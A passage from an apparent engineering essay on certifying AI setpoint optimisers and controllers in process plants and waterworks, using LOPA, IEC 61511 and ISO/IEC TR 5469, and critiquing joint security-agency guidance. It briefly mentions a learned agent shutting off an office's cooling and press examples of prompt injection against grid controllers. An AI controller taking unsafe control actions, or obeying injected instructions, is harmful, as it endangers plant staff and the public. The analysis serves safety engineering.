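a risk reduction of 100. That comfortably covers the 20 that the conventional controller requires, but it is only half of the 200 for the learned one. Testing every six months would just reach 200, with no margin. A factor of 2,000 would mean a test every 18 days, so in practice the plant would have to install duplicate thermometers and valves. The cost of those belongs in the business case for the optimiser, next to the steam it saves.

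If a yearly-tested trip must act ten times as often and the plant leaves it unchanged, the estimated frequency of a burst vessel rises from 1 in a million to 10 in a million a year. The plant then exceeds its target, even though the safety system still passes every test.

#### Reducing the demands instead

The other way to meet the target is to make the controller's mistakes rarer or harmless. A conventional limiter that blocks any setpoint above what the cooling can handle would qualify as a protection layer, with a credit of up to 10. But the learned controller is part of the BPCS and starts the event, so clause 9.3.4 allows only one BPCS layer. If the limiter and the operator's alarm both run in the BPCS, the plant can count only one, and the trip still needs a risk reduction factor of 200. If the alarm has its own thermometer and panel, the plant can count both, and the requirement returns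 to 20.

IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design ahead of protective devices, which here could mean increasing the cooling from 10 to 12.5 kW per degree. The reactor could then hold 165 °C, the top of the permitted range, with coolant at 20 °C, because the cooling could remove about 1,812 kW and the reaction would release 1,768 kW. A larger cooling system also keeps some of its benefit when the surfaces foul, although it needs recalculating for hot coolant.

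The plant can check its assumption about the controller after installation. Derbyshire lists collecting data on demands and reliability among the changes in the 2016 edition. If the true rate of dangerous excursions were 0.1 a year, the chance of seeing two or more in the first two years would be less than 2%. Two in that time would be strong evidence that the analysis used too low a rate, and the team should redo it without waiting for a third.

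### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies the controller

LOPA treats the learned controller as a source of demands. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives engineers two scales for deciding what else they need to know about it. The first, usage level, runs from A to D, with A and B each split by whether the AI can make decisions automatically.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model that decides when to trip |
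| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that checks the trip's thermometer for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A model that produces the trip's logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A model that proposes test cases for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The setpoint optimiser |
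| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model that receives copies of plant data and forecasts pump repairs |

The other scale, technology class, describes how far engineers can show that the AI is sound. They can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. For Class III, no known set of methods can. One system can contain several classes. In the report's example, a neural network's underlying software libraries are Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

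The setpoint optimiser is at Level C because it changes the demand rate, but its class depends on how developers built it. According to the report, a model is easier to reconcile with functional safety when it rests on a known scientific relationship. A controller that calculates its setpoint from the heat balance and estimates only the cooling per degree from data could plausibly be Class I. A deep network trained on historian data would probably be Class II if engineers can test it thoroughly over a defined range, and Class III if they cannot.

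The report's example table offers a route for Class I and Class II at Level C, but none for Class III. This is stricter than many plant managers would expect, since the optimiser is outside the SIS and its supplier may describe it as unrelated to safety. The table is only an example and is not binding. A plant can still try to move a Class III optimiser to Level D, but it would have to prove that a limiter prevents the model from affecting how often the process needs the trip.

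Under a note to the definition, Level C includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction and "whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk". In the reactor's calculation, the second condition depends on the trip. If the trip was designed for a factor of 20, a controller that fails once a year is critical because the risk is ten times the target. With a factor of 200, the same failure rate keeps the risk within the target. But the optimiser does not reduce risk, so even then it meets only the second condition.

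The report also describes the reverse move, for developers who cannot build a reliable way of judging the AI's answers, as often happens with reinforcement learning. They can redesign the system so that the AI no longer influences the risk directly, "effectively converting to Usage Level C". For a model that decides when to trip, this would mean returning the decision to a fixed limit at 175 °C.

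### Standards under revision

The standards for AI inside a safety function are older and narrower than the AI that vendors now offer. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, which covers software, lists AI as a technique for correcting faults. It makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer can still use it at those levels with a good enough justification, but few would want to argue the case with an assessor. The entry also offers no useful guidance on a learned controller in the BPCS, which the standard does not require a plant to develop as safety software.

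An annex to ISO/IEC TR 5469 records that this entry is under review for future editions, along with one on software that reconfigures itself while running. The groups drafting the two documents were in contact from early on. Egawa and Mariani's standards workshop slides, *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022), describe the technical report as developed in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508-3. According to the slides, one of the report's three subjects is the use of non-AI safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment, as at the reactor.

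Their November 2022 slides forecast the report for summer 2023, but it appeared in 2024, so such forecasts call for caution. European standards bodies received the draft of Part 5 of the third edition of IEC 61508 for comment on 9 May 2025, according to CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-5:2025* (2025). Part 5 gives examples of methods for determining SILs. A plant designing a trip in 2026 still works to the 2010 edition.

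ISO and IEC have also been drafting a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow the technical report. Unlike the report, which only provides information, the specification can contain requirements that an assessor can check. Plant operators who want to rely on it should confirm which parts ISO has published, since unpublished parts can still change.

### What counts as proof

Two kinds of evidence can show that a control or safety system is good enough: a specification with tests that show the system meets it, and a long enough record of operation without failure. Both are possible for the trip but difficult to obtain for a learned controller.

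#### Testing against a specification

IEC 61511 requires a specification for the SIS, and Derbyshire notes that the 2016 edition made it mandatory for the specification to be clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible. For the reactor's trip, one line might read "close the feed valve within five seconds when the temperature reaches 175 °C". A technician can raise the signal to 175 °C, time the valve and record a pass or fail. A programmer can point to the lines of code that carry out the requirement.

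No such line exists for a learned model, because the training data take the place of most of the specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469 identifies several consequences for testing:

- Engineers cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement, because the requirement is spread across the data.
- In ordinary safety software, engineers can test each protective measure separately. If developers add hot-day records to a training set, nobody can find the part of the model that handles hot days and test it alone.
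- Tests that follow the structure of the code reveal little. A simple neural network runs the same multiplications for any input, so a single test can execute every line while leaving nearly every operating condition untried.

Developers can supply part of the missing specification by writing requirements for the controller's behaviour, such as "never choose a setpoint that the cooling cannot hold". They then need a way to check whether each answer is right, which testers call an oracle. The reactor has a good one, because the heat balance gives the highest safe temperature for any coolant temperature. Where a process has no such formula, as many do not, developers often compare the model with another model. The report warns that this is likely to miss hazardous scenarios if both learned from the same data.

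#### Counting failure-free demands

The alternative is statistics. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent demand, the chance that it passes *n* demands in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When that chance falls to 5%, a perfect run shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than *p*. For 0.01 this takes 299 demands, the same number as for the operator drills. The trip's three targets need the following:

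| Required risk reduction | Highest allowed failure probability | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 59 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 598 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 5,990 |

Engineers combine failure records from many similar thermometers and valves with a design whose failure modes they understand, then prove the particular installation with a few tests rather than testing one trip 5,990 times. ISO/IEC TR 5469 makes a similar distinction. For a stopping function, it suggests repeating the final on-site test enough times to show that its parameters stay within a limit. For an AI function that detects people, it suggests a large test database, sized from the target failure rate.

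#### Counting failure-free hours

A controller acts continuously, so its record is measured in hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of none in a given time is e^(−rate × time), which falls to 5% when rate × time reaches about 3. The plant therefore needs a failure-free running time about three times as long as the average interval between failures it wants to demonstrate.

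| Claim about the controller | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure a year | 3 years |
| Fewer than 1 in ten years | 30 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | About 300,000 hours, or 34 years |

One failure during that time raises the last requirement to about 54 years. Strictly speaking, retraining restarts the count, because the new version is a different controller.

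Conventional loops avoid this problem because there are so many of them. A plant with 100 similar loops accumulates 300,000 hours in about four months, so Marszal's remark that plants don't see ten loop failures a year carries statistical weight. A learned controller trained on one plant's records has no similar controllers to combine hours with. A vendor that installed the same trained model at many nearly identical units could pool their records if it could show that the units were alike.

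Even a year of operation without a dangerous failure is too little to show that a learned controller has a low rate of such failures. At the best-known chemical plant with a learned controller, in Japan, a reinforcement-learning agent from Yokogawa controlled a distillation column for 35 days in a row in early 2022, moving valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. The plant then belonged to JSR. Its current owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the agent in 2023 after about a year of use. The 35 days were a long run for a first use of this kind, but they amount to only 840 hours. If no dangerous failures occurred in that time, the run would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 280 hours, or one every 12 days. A failure-free year would show a rate below about three a year. By the same calculation, the 2,000 hours without a temperature violation at a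 Chinese data centre show a rate below about 13 violations a year.

These figures are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower, but they show why the column's safety cannot rest on the agent's record. When Yokogawa connected its agents at the Fadhili gas plant, it kept the plant's existing safety functions in force. For LOPA, though, an analyst would need to know where those functions run. Interlocks in the production control system fall under clause 9.3.4, so if the agent is the initiating cause, only one layer in that system could earn credit, with a risk reduction factor of no more than 10. Functions in a separate SIS could earn whatever their SIL supports.

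#### Simulated hours

A simulator can run 300,000 hours of operation in a few days, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 encourages simulation for conditions that are too dangerous or too expensive to create in the plant. But those hours only show how the controller performs on the simulated reactor. If the simulator overstates the cooling by even 2%, a controller can pass every simulated hour and still cause a runaway in the plant. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore asks engineers to validate the simulator before they use it to approve an AI system, by checking that it suits the purpose, can reveal faults, is free of coding errors and reproduces real measurements. For the reactor, those measurements would have to include the cooling system near full capacity, which a cautiously run plant rarely reaches.

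Statistical claims are also valid only if the test conditions resemble those the controller will meet. The report suggests including rare, high-impact events in the test data more often than they occur in reality, in proportion to their risk. This helps find failures, but the raw failure rate in the tests no longer estimates the failure rate in service. If half of the tests involve hot coolant but the plant has it only one day in 500, engineers have to weight the results for each condition before using them in LOPA.

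### The agencies on testing, certification and language models

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test AI in stages, but they do not connect the amount of testing to the failure rate the plant intends to claim. An operator who follows the advice could run the optimiser on a test rig for a month, see no failures, and leave a rate of 0.1 failures a year in the risk analysis, even though a month without failure supports only a claim of fewer than about 36 a year.

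The agencies list "Safety Certifications" among the compliance challenges and warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The warning is correct, and for AI inside a safety function it is probably the most important sentence in the document. The ETSI documents they recommend deal with securing AI and would not help an operator whose system cannot meet those standards. IEC 61511 is more practical. Under it, a controller does not need a safety certificate if the operator claims no better than the ordinary failure rate and no protective credit for it, and a separate system that can be certified provides the protection. The agencies give no advice on keeping that system separate from the AI.

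The agencies come closest to addressing the demand rate in their entry on reliability, which lists an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions". An optimiser that runs a reactor close to its cooling limit tightly couples the coolant supply to the trip, because even a small rise in coolant temperature then places a demand on the shutdown system. But the agencies give no way to estimate how often that system will have to act.

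The agencies warn against letting large language models make safety decisions because these models can fabricate plausible but false information. A process-safety engineer would agree with the advice but might find the reason too narrow. A small neural network that decides when to trip a reactor cannot fabricate text, but it is no easier to approve if nobody can specify its behaviour or accumulate enough failure-free demands. For both models, the usage levels and classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469 depend on what the AI can do to the safety function and what engineers can prove about it. By those criteria, a language model that summarises maintenance records for a technician may be acceptable, while a compact predictive model that keeps a process in a safe state may not be.

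## Is the weight given to non-adversarial hazards enough?

An operator who followed the joint principles faithfully could still install the reactor's setpoint optimiser without recalculating how reliable the trip has to be. This may be a serious fault in the guidance, or it may be a reasonable division of labour between security agencies and safety authorities. The case for calling it a fault has four premises:

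1. Most harm from control systems involves no attacker.
2. The guidance gives engineers less to act on for these failures than for attacks.
3. Guidance affects whom plants consult and what they pay for.
4. No other official text makes up the difference.

If all four hold, the guidance gives too little weight to failures without an attacker.

The claim that non-adversarial hazards get too little weight could mean too little compared with attacks, or too little for a plant to protect itself. The first premise is needed only for the comparison. Even if attackers caused four in five accidents, a plant would still need to know how to prevent the rest. The argument that plants need more guidance on these hazards is convincing for small sites that no process-safety rule covers, but much weaker for a refinery that already follows IEC 61511.

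### Accidents without an attacker

The best-known evidence is an HSE analysis, about thirty years old, of 34 incidents involving control systems. It identified the stage of the system's life at which the primary cause of each incident arose. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*.

| Stage of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
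|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and changes after commissioning account for 22 of the 34 incidents. Learned controllers add difficulty at both stages, because data replace much of the specification and every retraining is a change. If the pattern still holds, these are also the stages where most control system failures originate.

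The study cannot show what share of harm comes from attacks, because HSE sorted incidents by stage and had no category for deliberate attacks. The incidents were also not a random sample. HSE used them to show designers and users that they could have prevented obvious defects. The second edition of *Out of control* (2003) kept the 1995 analysis unchanged, and HSE said the findings were still valid despite advances in control technology. That was seven years before the discovery of Stuxnet, the first widely known malware built to damage industrial equipment.

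HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* lists failure to control process conditions among the main or underlying causes of many major accidents, including Buncefield and Texas City. At Buncefield, an English fuel depot, a level gauge stuck in December 2005 while petrol was flowing into a tank, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, operators overfilled a distillation tower while its instruments gave misleading readings, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Neither accident involved an attacker. In both, people relied on wrong readings, and a learned controller using the same instruments would have done so too.

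There is much less evidence about learned controllers themselves. The clearest case so far in this comparison is the office testbed, where an agent shut off the cooling on an unusually warm March afternoon and the only effect was a stuffy room.

Reporting arrangements probably add to the imbalance. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) summarises a June 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with officials, researchers and representatives of five infrastructure sectors. It found well-established channels for sharing information about cybersecurity but nothing comparable for AI, and it was unclear where anyone should report AI safety problems. The joint principles do little to change this. CISA and its partners refer readers to a playbook for sharing information on AI cybersecurity incidents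 and vulnerabilities, and they ask vendors to disclose signs of bad advice or inappropriate action, but they name no place where a plant could report that its optimiser had overheated a reactor. Counts of reported AI incidents may therefore overrepresent attacks.

Some commentators expect accidents to become prominent anyway. Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) reports a forecast by research firm Gartner that AI problems will shut down national critical infrastructure in a major country by 2028, with no attacker needed. HSToday's column *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* calls the unpredictability of learned behaviour an underappreciated risk. Both are opinions about the future and do not add to the count of past harm.

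### How far the past is a guide

An obvious objection is that attackers are getting better, so shares from the 1990s are a poor guide to the 2020s. The agencies themselves predict in the joint principles that AI-enabled attacks on IT and OT will increase as more AI systems come into use.

Recent evidence supports the prediction. In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the US Environmental Protection Agency warned of a threat to Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and machines. The attackers were searching the internet for exposed PLCs with outdated software and using AI to write exploitation scripts, which they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a summary for water utilities, stresses that the agencies regard this as an active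 threat and that the targeting extends beyond Siemens equipment.

The harm so far is smaller than the wording suggests. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, the activity was mainly reconnaissance, capability development and testing, rather than confirmed destructive attacks. But the attackers were seeking read and write access to the PLCs' memory, configuration and control logic. Someone with that access could change how a plant runs or sabotage the conventional loop it relies on when it switches its learned controller off, so securing PLCs also protects the fallback.

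The OT Cyber Coalition takes a similar view of the threat in its November report, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the Administration. One of the three groups of recommendations concerns resilience during disruption, which would help a plant whatever the cause.

#### Comparing the two risks at one reactor

Whether accidents or attacks matter more at a given plant depends on which safeguards each can get past. If a learned controller drives a cooled reactor towards runaway once a year and the automatic shutdown reduces the risk 200-fold, the vessel bursts about once every 200 years.

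A capable attacker would disable the trip and silence the alarm first, leaving only the relief valve, which has no software to attack. If the valve fails one time in 100, one successful attack every 2,000 years would add as much risk as the controller does.

| Trip's risk reduction | Bursts per million years from the controller | Successful attacks that would add the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 years |
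| 20 | 50 | 1 in 200 years |

The second row describes the plant that installed the optimiser without changing the old trip. Its accident risk is ten times as high, so attacks would have to succeed ten times as often to match it. A security agency could therefore be right to prioritise attacks at well-protected plants even if, as an engineer might argue, a bad setpoint is the more urgent problem at this one.

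No one has a dependable figure for how often such attacks will succeed. The independent trip is meant to make them difficult, but they are still possible. In 2017, malware known as Triton reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the plant shut down when the controllers detected a fault.

#### Many plants at once

Attackers can strike many plants on the same day, whereas pumps normally break one at a time, and a country can cope with one failed waterworks much more easily than with 40. This is probably the best reason for a national security agency to concentrate on attacks.

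Shared models weaken that reason. If a vendor sells the same optimiser to 40 plants in one region, a heatwave could take all 40 outside the training data on the same afternoon. Similarly, three scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned in January 2024 about concentrating essential systems in a handful of cloud companies. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that several large cloud-related outages have since demonstrated those risks. A plant that runs its optimiser in the cloud would share them with every other customer of its cloud company.

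The historical record therefore supports the first premise well, but whether it will hold in the future is uncertain. The premise is still enough for the argument about what plants need, because accidents without an attacker have killed people and no one expects them to stop.

### What engineers can act on

The second premise is the easiest to establish. Nine of the ten risks in the joint principles can arise without an attacker, but the agencies name established methods mainly for the tenth. They have good reason not to write advice on process-safety methods themselves, since a short statement of principles is arguably the wrong place for it, and poor advice on hazard analysis from a security agency would arguably do more damage than none. But that does not explain why they recommend three documents on securing AI and none on AI in safety functions.

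#### What the defenders value

Published reactions came largely from security companies, and most were favourable. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, wrote one of the fullest defences of the guidance, *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, in CyberScoop. She considers the clear distinction between safety and security one of its central contributions. In her example, a generative model at a waterworks misreads unusual sensor data, and its recommendation changes the chemical dosing while every security control is intact. She also describes a model at an ageing refinery that drifts until its predicted failure thresholds are too low.

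Kelley's examples are good and show that a security specialist can take the safety message from the text. But her solution is for AI to advise, not control. April Lenhard of the security firm Qualys similarly describes AI as an extra set of eyes. The agencies don't go that far. They advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, and their table of uses includes models that run on local controllers. Anyone who has already decided to let a model write setpoints gets less help from the guidance than Kelley's summary implies.

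In comments published by Professional Security, Rob Demain, chief executive of the security firm e2e-assure, listed "model drift and mis-generalisation that can lead to unsafe control actions" among his concerns. Mis-generalisation here is close to extrapolation, which the agencies mention only as part of drift. He also fears that AI recommendations will override manual checks and that AI connections give attackers new ways in. The guidance covers the last of these concerns best.

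#### An endorsement that goes too far

A comment by Marcus Fowler, who runs the federal business of the security company Darktrace, gives some cause for concern. *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* (Sivesind, 2025) quotes him welcoming the agencies' emphasis on anomaly detection and safe operating bounds, and calling the "shift from static thresholds to behavior-based oversight" essential. Darktrace contributed to the guidance and sells anomaly detection.

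The agencies' sentence is about software safety thresholds, and Fowler's wording fits the reading in which detectors replace fixed limits. Fowler may have been thinking of intrusion detection, where a fixed threshold often works poorly because attackers learn to stay under it. But a manager who wanted to remove the reactor's 161 °C limit could now cite a contributor in support, even though no attacker is trying to evade that limit.

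#### An older complaint

Before the joint principles were published, a commentary on Energy Central, written after attacks on Unitronics PLCs at American water utilities, complained that none of CISA's OT guidance had addressed problems with field devices, such as sensors and actuators. The joint principles partly answer this complaint, because the agencies want staff to check AI outputs against other sensors. However, their table of uses lists field devices as a source of data for models without warning that the data may be wrong. A warning about the need to collect good sensor data comes later, in the list of risks.

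### Whom plants consult and what they pay for

The third premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It consists of expert opinion, the wording of the guidance and how journalists reported it. None of this measures what plants did after reading the guidance.

An expert quoted in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA* considers such guidance influential because it gives owners and engineers "something concrete to point to" when they resist unsafe projects. That benefit depends on what the guidance contains. An engineer at the reactor could cite the joint principles to demand a software bill of materials from the optimiser's vendor, but no comparable passage supports a demand for a second thermometer and valve on the trip.

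The agencies' advice on the business case has the same gap. They want owners to weigh security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety, but their examples of what an AI system may add to the plant are hardware and software for running models, and security infrastructure to protect a larger attack surface. A project manager who budgeted from those examples would include a firewall but could miss the upgrade that the reactor's trip needs. That upgrade could cost enough to change the decision about whether to buy the optimiser.

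#### How the press passed it on

Journalists summarized the guidance in different ways. Sivesind told security professionals that "AI risks are fundamentally data risks" and that their immediate priority was to establish where data came from, using tamper-proof logs and cryptographic signatures. Signatures can show that no one altered the reactor's records, but those records still contain no hot days. Sivesind's article also covers drift, human oversight and manual override, so it does not treat attacks as the only hazard. The four experts it quotes all work for security vendors, and one discusses only remote access and stolen identities.

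TechRepublic's *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* illustrated the heightened risk with fake prompt injections that shut down power grids or empty water supplies. In a prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model hidden instructions. SecurityWeek's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure OT* was more balanced, reporting that poor training data and drift could cause inaccurate alerts and safety risks, and that staff could lose the ability to run systems themselves.

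Security publications naturally interview security experts, so the agencies cannot fairly be blamed for every choice of interviewee. But the coverage does show that security professionals heard about the guidance first. A process-safety engineer who reads none of these publications may learn of it only when the security department circulates a checklist.

#### Who owns the risk

Confusion about responsibility for AI risk existed before the joint principles. One participant at the Georgetown workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior managers pass to each other. Crichton and colleagues report that organisations struggled with the unclear boundary between AI safety and AI security, and often did not know how to apply NIST's AI framework alongside its cybersecurity framework. Microsoft helped to pay for the workshop, which included the water and energy sectors but not chemicals.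 Its findings may not carry over to a chemical plant, where responsibility for process safety is usually better defined.

The joint principles should help a little. CISA and its partners want owners to define who is responsible for what, partly to prevent confusion after a safety incident. But their list of people who should take part omits process-safety staff, which makes it easy for owners to give the whole job to security.

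The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, takes a broader view in its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on AI and infrastructure. The project starts from the premise that solutions for resilience will often come from "non-cyber-oriented approaches". It calls for AI, security and engineering specialists to work with the people who run the services. That would bring a reactor's operators into the discussion early enough for someone to ask whether the optimiser needs to run so close to the cooling limit.

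#### Does voluntary guidance matter?

Voluntary texts can still influence companies, so the joint principles' voluntary status does not fully answer the third premise. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that they may need to update their governance, data practices and incident-response plans as regulators pay more attention to AI. It also expects more pressure on vendors to disclose information about their models and report on safety. Companies that receive this advice are likely to treat the principles as a benchmark, despite the disclaimer.

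Another reply is that industrial security may itself be short of money, in which case its budget would be a poor source of funding for better trips. The industrial security company Dragos argues in *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* that the security of IT systems and AI models is getting attention while the security of industrial systems lags behind. Dragos has a commercial interest in this claim, but many engineers would agree with it. The optimiser project should pay for the extra protection, because it creates the extra demands on the trip and earns the savings.

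The most persuasive reply is that process-safety law already binds many plants. A refinery that handles large quantities of flammable material must analyse its hazards and manage changes, whatever the cybersecurity guidance includes. In Britain, HSE treats IEC 61511 as good practice, and American regulators treat the equivalent ISA standard similarly. At such a plant, the safety department should examine a new setpoint optimiser before use. The guidance could still cause problems there if managers classified the optimiser as an IT project, but it would be only one influence among several.

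### A small waterworks

In the United States, the main process-safety rules apply only to sites that hold more than a set quantity of listed chemicals. A waterworks with large cylinders of chlorine gas may well come under them, but a small one that disinfects with liquid hypochlorite, essentially strong bleach, generally does not.

The following waterworks is invented. It serves 2,000 people and normally treats 30 cubic metres an hour during the day. It aims for 2 mg of chlorine per litre, so the dosing pump delivers

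30 m³ per hour × 2 g per m³ = 60 g per hour.

A vendor installs a learned controller that forecasts demand from the time of day, the weather and past consumption, and sets the pump to match. One weekday a main bursts, the operators isolate most of the town, and the flow drops to 6 cubic metres an hour. The model's training data included no flow that low at noon, so it still forecasts 30. The pump keeps delivering 60 g an hour, and the remaining customers get water with 10 mg per litre, which is five times the intended dose and enough to irritate their eyes and stomachs.

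US drinking-water law limits chlorine to an annual average of 4 mg per litre. Eight hours at 10 mg per litre would raise that average by less than 0.01 mg per litre, so the utility could comply with the law even if no one was checking the controller.

The law on water-system resilience does not fill the gap either. It requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks from "malevolent acts and natural hazards", and a mistaken forecast is neither. These systems must also assess the resilience of their automated systems, and a careful assessor could include a dosing error there. The requirement does not apply to the town in the example because it is too small.

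#### What the guidance offers it

The joint principles would be useful to this utility. The agencies advise owners to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before buying a more complex one. A conventional pump that follows the flow meter would have cut the dose to 12 g an hour at once, so the utility probably should not have bought the model. The agencies also advise staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, and checking the flow meter would have revealed the problem.

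The guidance would not help the utility design its protection. An independent chlorine analyser could stop the dosing pump at 4 mg per litre, but untreated water would then flow to the town unless the works also stopped its supply and relied on stored water. A tank of 200 cubic metres would meet normal daytime demand for less than seven hours. Someone has to plan for this in advance, and a two-person utility is unlikely to employ a functional-safety engineer.

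Crichton and colleagues report that gaps in resources between infrastructure providers strongly affect how well they can manage AI risks. They recommend more support for poorer providers, including money, staff and formal arrangements for mutual assistance.

In 2024 the danger still lay mostly in the future. In the sources they reviewed, Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term example of AI in the water sector's operational technology, although the material from the US environmental regulator was out of date. But many water utilities are losing experienced staff to retirement, as Kelley notes in CyberScoop. A controller that needs less attention will appeal most to the utilities with the fewest staff.

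The reply that other rules already cover the hazard does not work for a site like this, because the joint principles may be the only official advice on AI in control systems that its staff ever see.

### What safety authorities have published

The fourth premise is false as stated, because safety authorities have written about AI too. Japan's economy, labour and fire authorities issued guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety in 2020 and revised them in 2021. The guidelines have owners set the reliability a model needs according to the harm its errors could cause and the other safeguards in place. Their example uses include optimising how a plant runs, which is much closer to the cooled reactor than either worked example in the joint principles.

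In a joint 2024 paper on AI, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada advise developers to consider the severity of a failure together with the system's autonomy. An optimiser that writes its own setpoints would be highly autonomous, and a nuclear operator would then have to examine what a wrong setpoint could do. Cybersecurity agencies from all three countries signed the joint principles about a year later.

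HSE's guidance on AI is shorter and more general than the joint principles. HSE expects employers to assess the risks of AI uses that affect health and safety and to put controls in place, including against cyber threats. It starts from the harm and treats an attack as one possible cause, the reverse of the order in the joint principles. It gives no method specific to learned controllers, but existing duties already cover them.

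The resource list at the end of the joint principles includes none of these texts, and the agencies could close part of the gap by adding them. That would not be enough for the small waterworks, however, because the nuclear paper is written for a heavily regulated industry and the Japanese guidelines are written for plants with specialists who can apply them.

#### The EU AI Act's distinction

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 separates safety from security more sharply than the joint principles do. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components, and states that components intended solely for cybersecurity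 should not count.

At the waterworks, a model that monitors water pressure to protect the pipes could fall into this category, but one that detects network intruders would not. The developer of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The Act also requires such systems to withstand errors and faults, and separately to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities, so a developer who met only the security requirement would not comply.

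The distinction is less helpful for setpoint optimisers. The same recital describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A controller that runs the plant is arguably necessary for the plant to function, so the owner could claim the controller is not a safety component. The Act's formal definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers health and safety. On a natural reading, that would cover the chlorine controller.

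The list also leaves out chemical plants. The reactor's optimiser could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of a product covered by other EU law, such as certain pressure equipment, but most add-on software for choosing setpoints would probably not qualify. Once the high-risk duties apply, the Act will do more for European water and energy utilities than for the reactor.

#### The Carnegie paper

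Pendleton and colleagues published their paper on 3 December 2026, exactly a year after the joint principles. Their view of the United States is close to the fourth premise. They write that few guardrails have emerged there to ensure that people understand and manage AI's most acute risks, which they consider especially important for critical infrastructure.

They count model failures as well as attacks among those risks. They compare the failure of a model at a bank, which might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. They also draw a comparison with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with. Security agencies can cite that history as a reason to secure AI from the start this time, while process engineers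 can cite it as a reason to consider what a new technology does to the plant before it becomes hard to remove.

The authors also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in. At the reactor, if the plant cuts the night shift because the optimiser needs less attention, the operator's response to the alarm may no longer qualify for its tenfold risk-reduction credit, and the trip would have to provide that reduction instead.

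Pendleton and colleagues think the remedies are urgent because later changes will be difficult and very expensive. The reactor's extra thermometer and valve are easiest to justify while the optimiser is still a proposal. After two years of steam savings and no accidents, a safety engineer who asks for them will be arguing against an apparently good record, even though two failure-free years are only enough evidence to claim fewer than about 1.5 dangerous failures a year.
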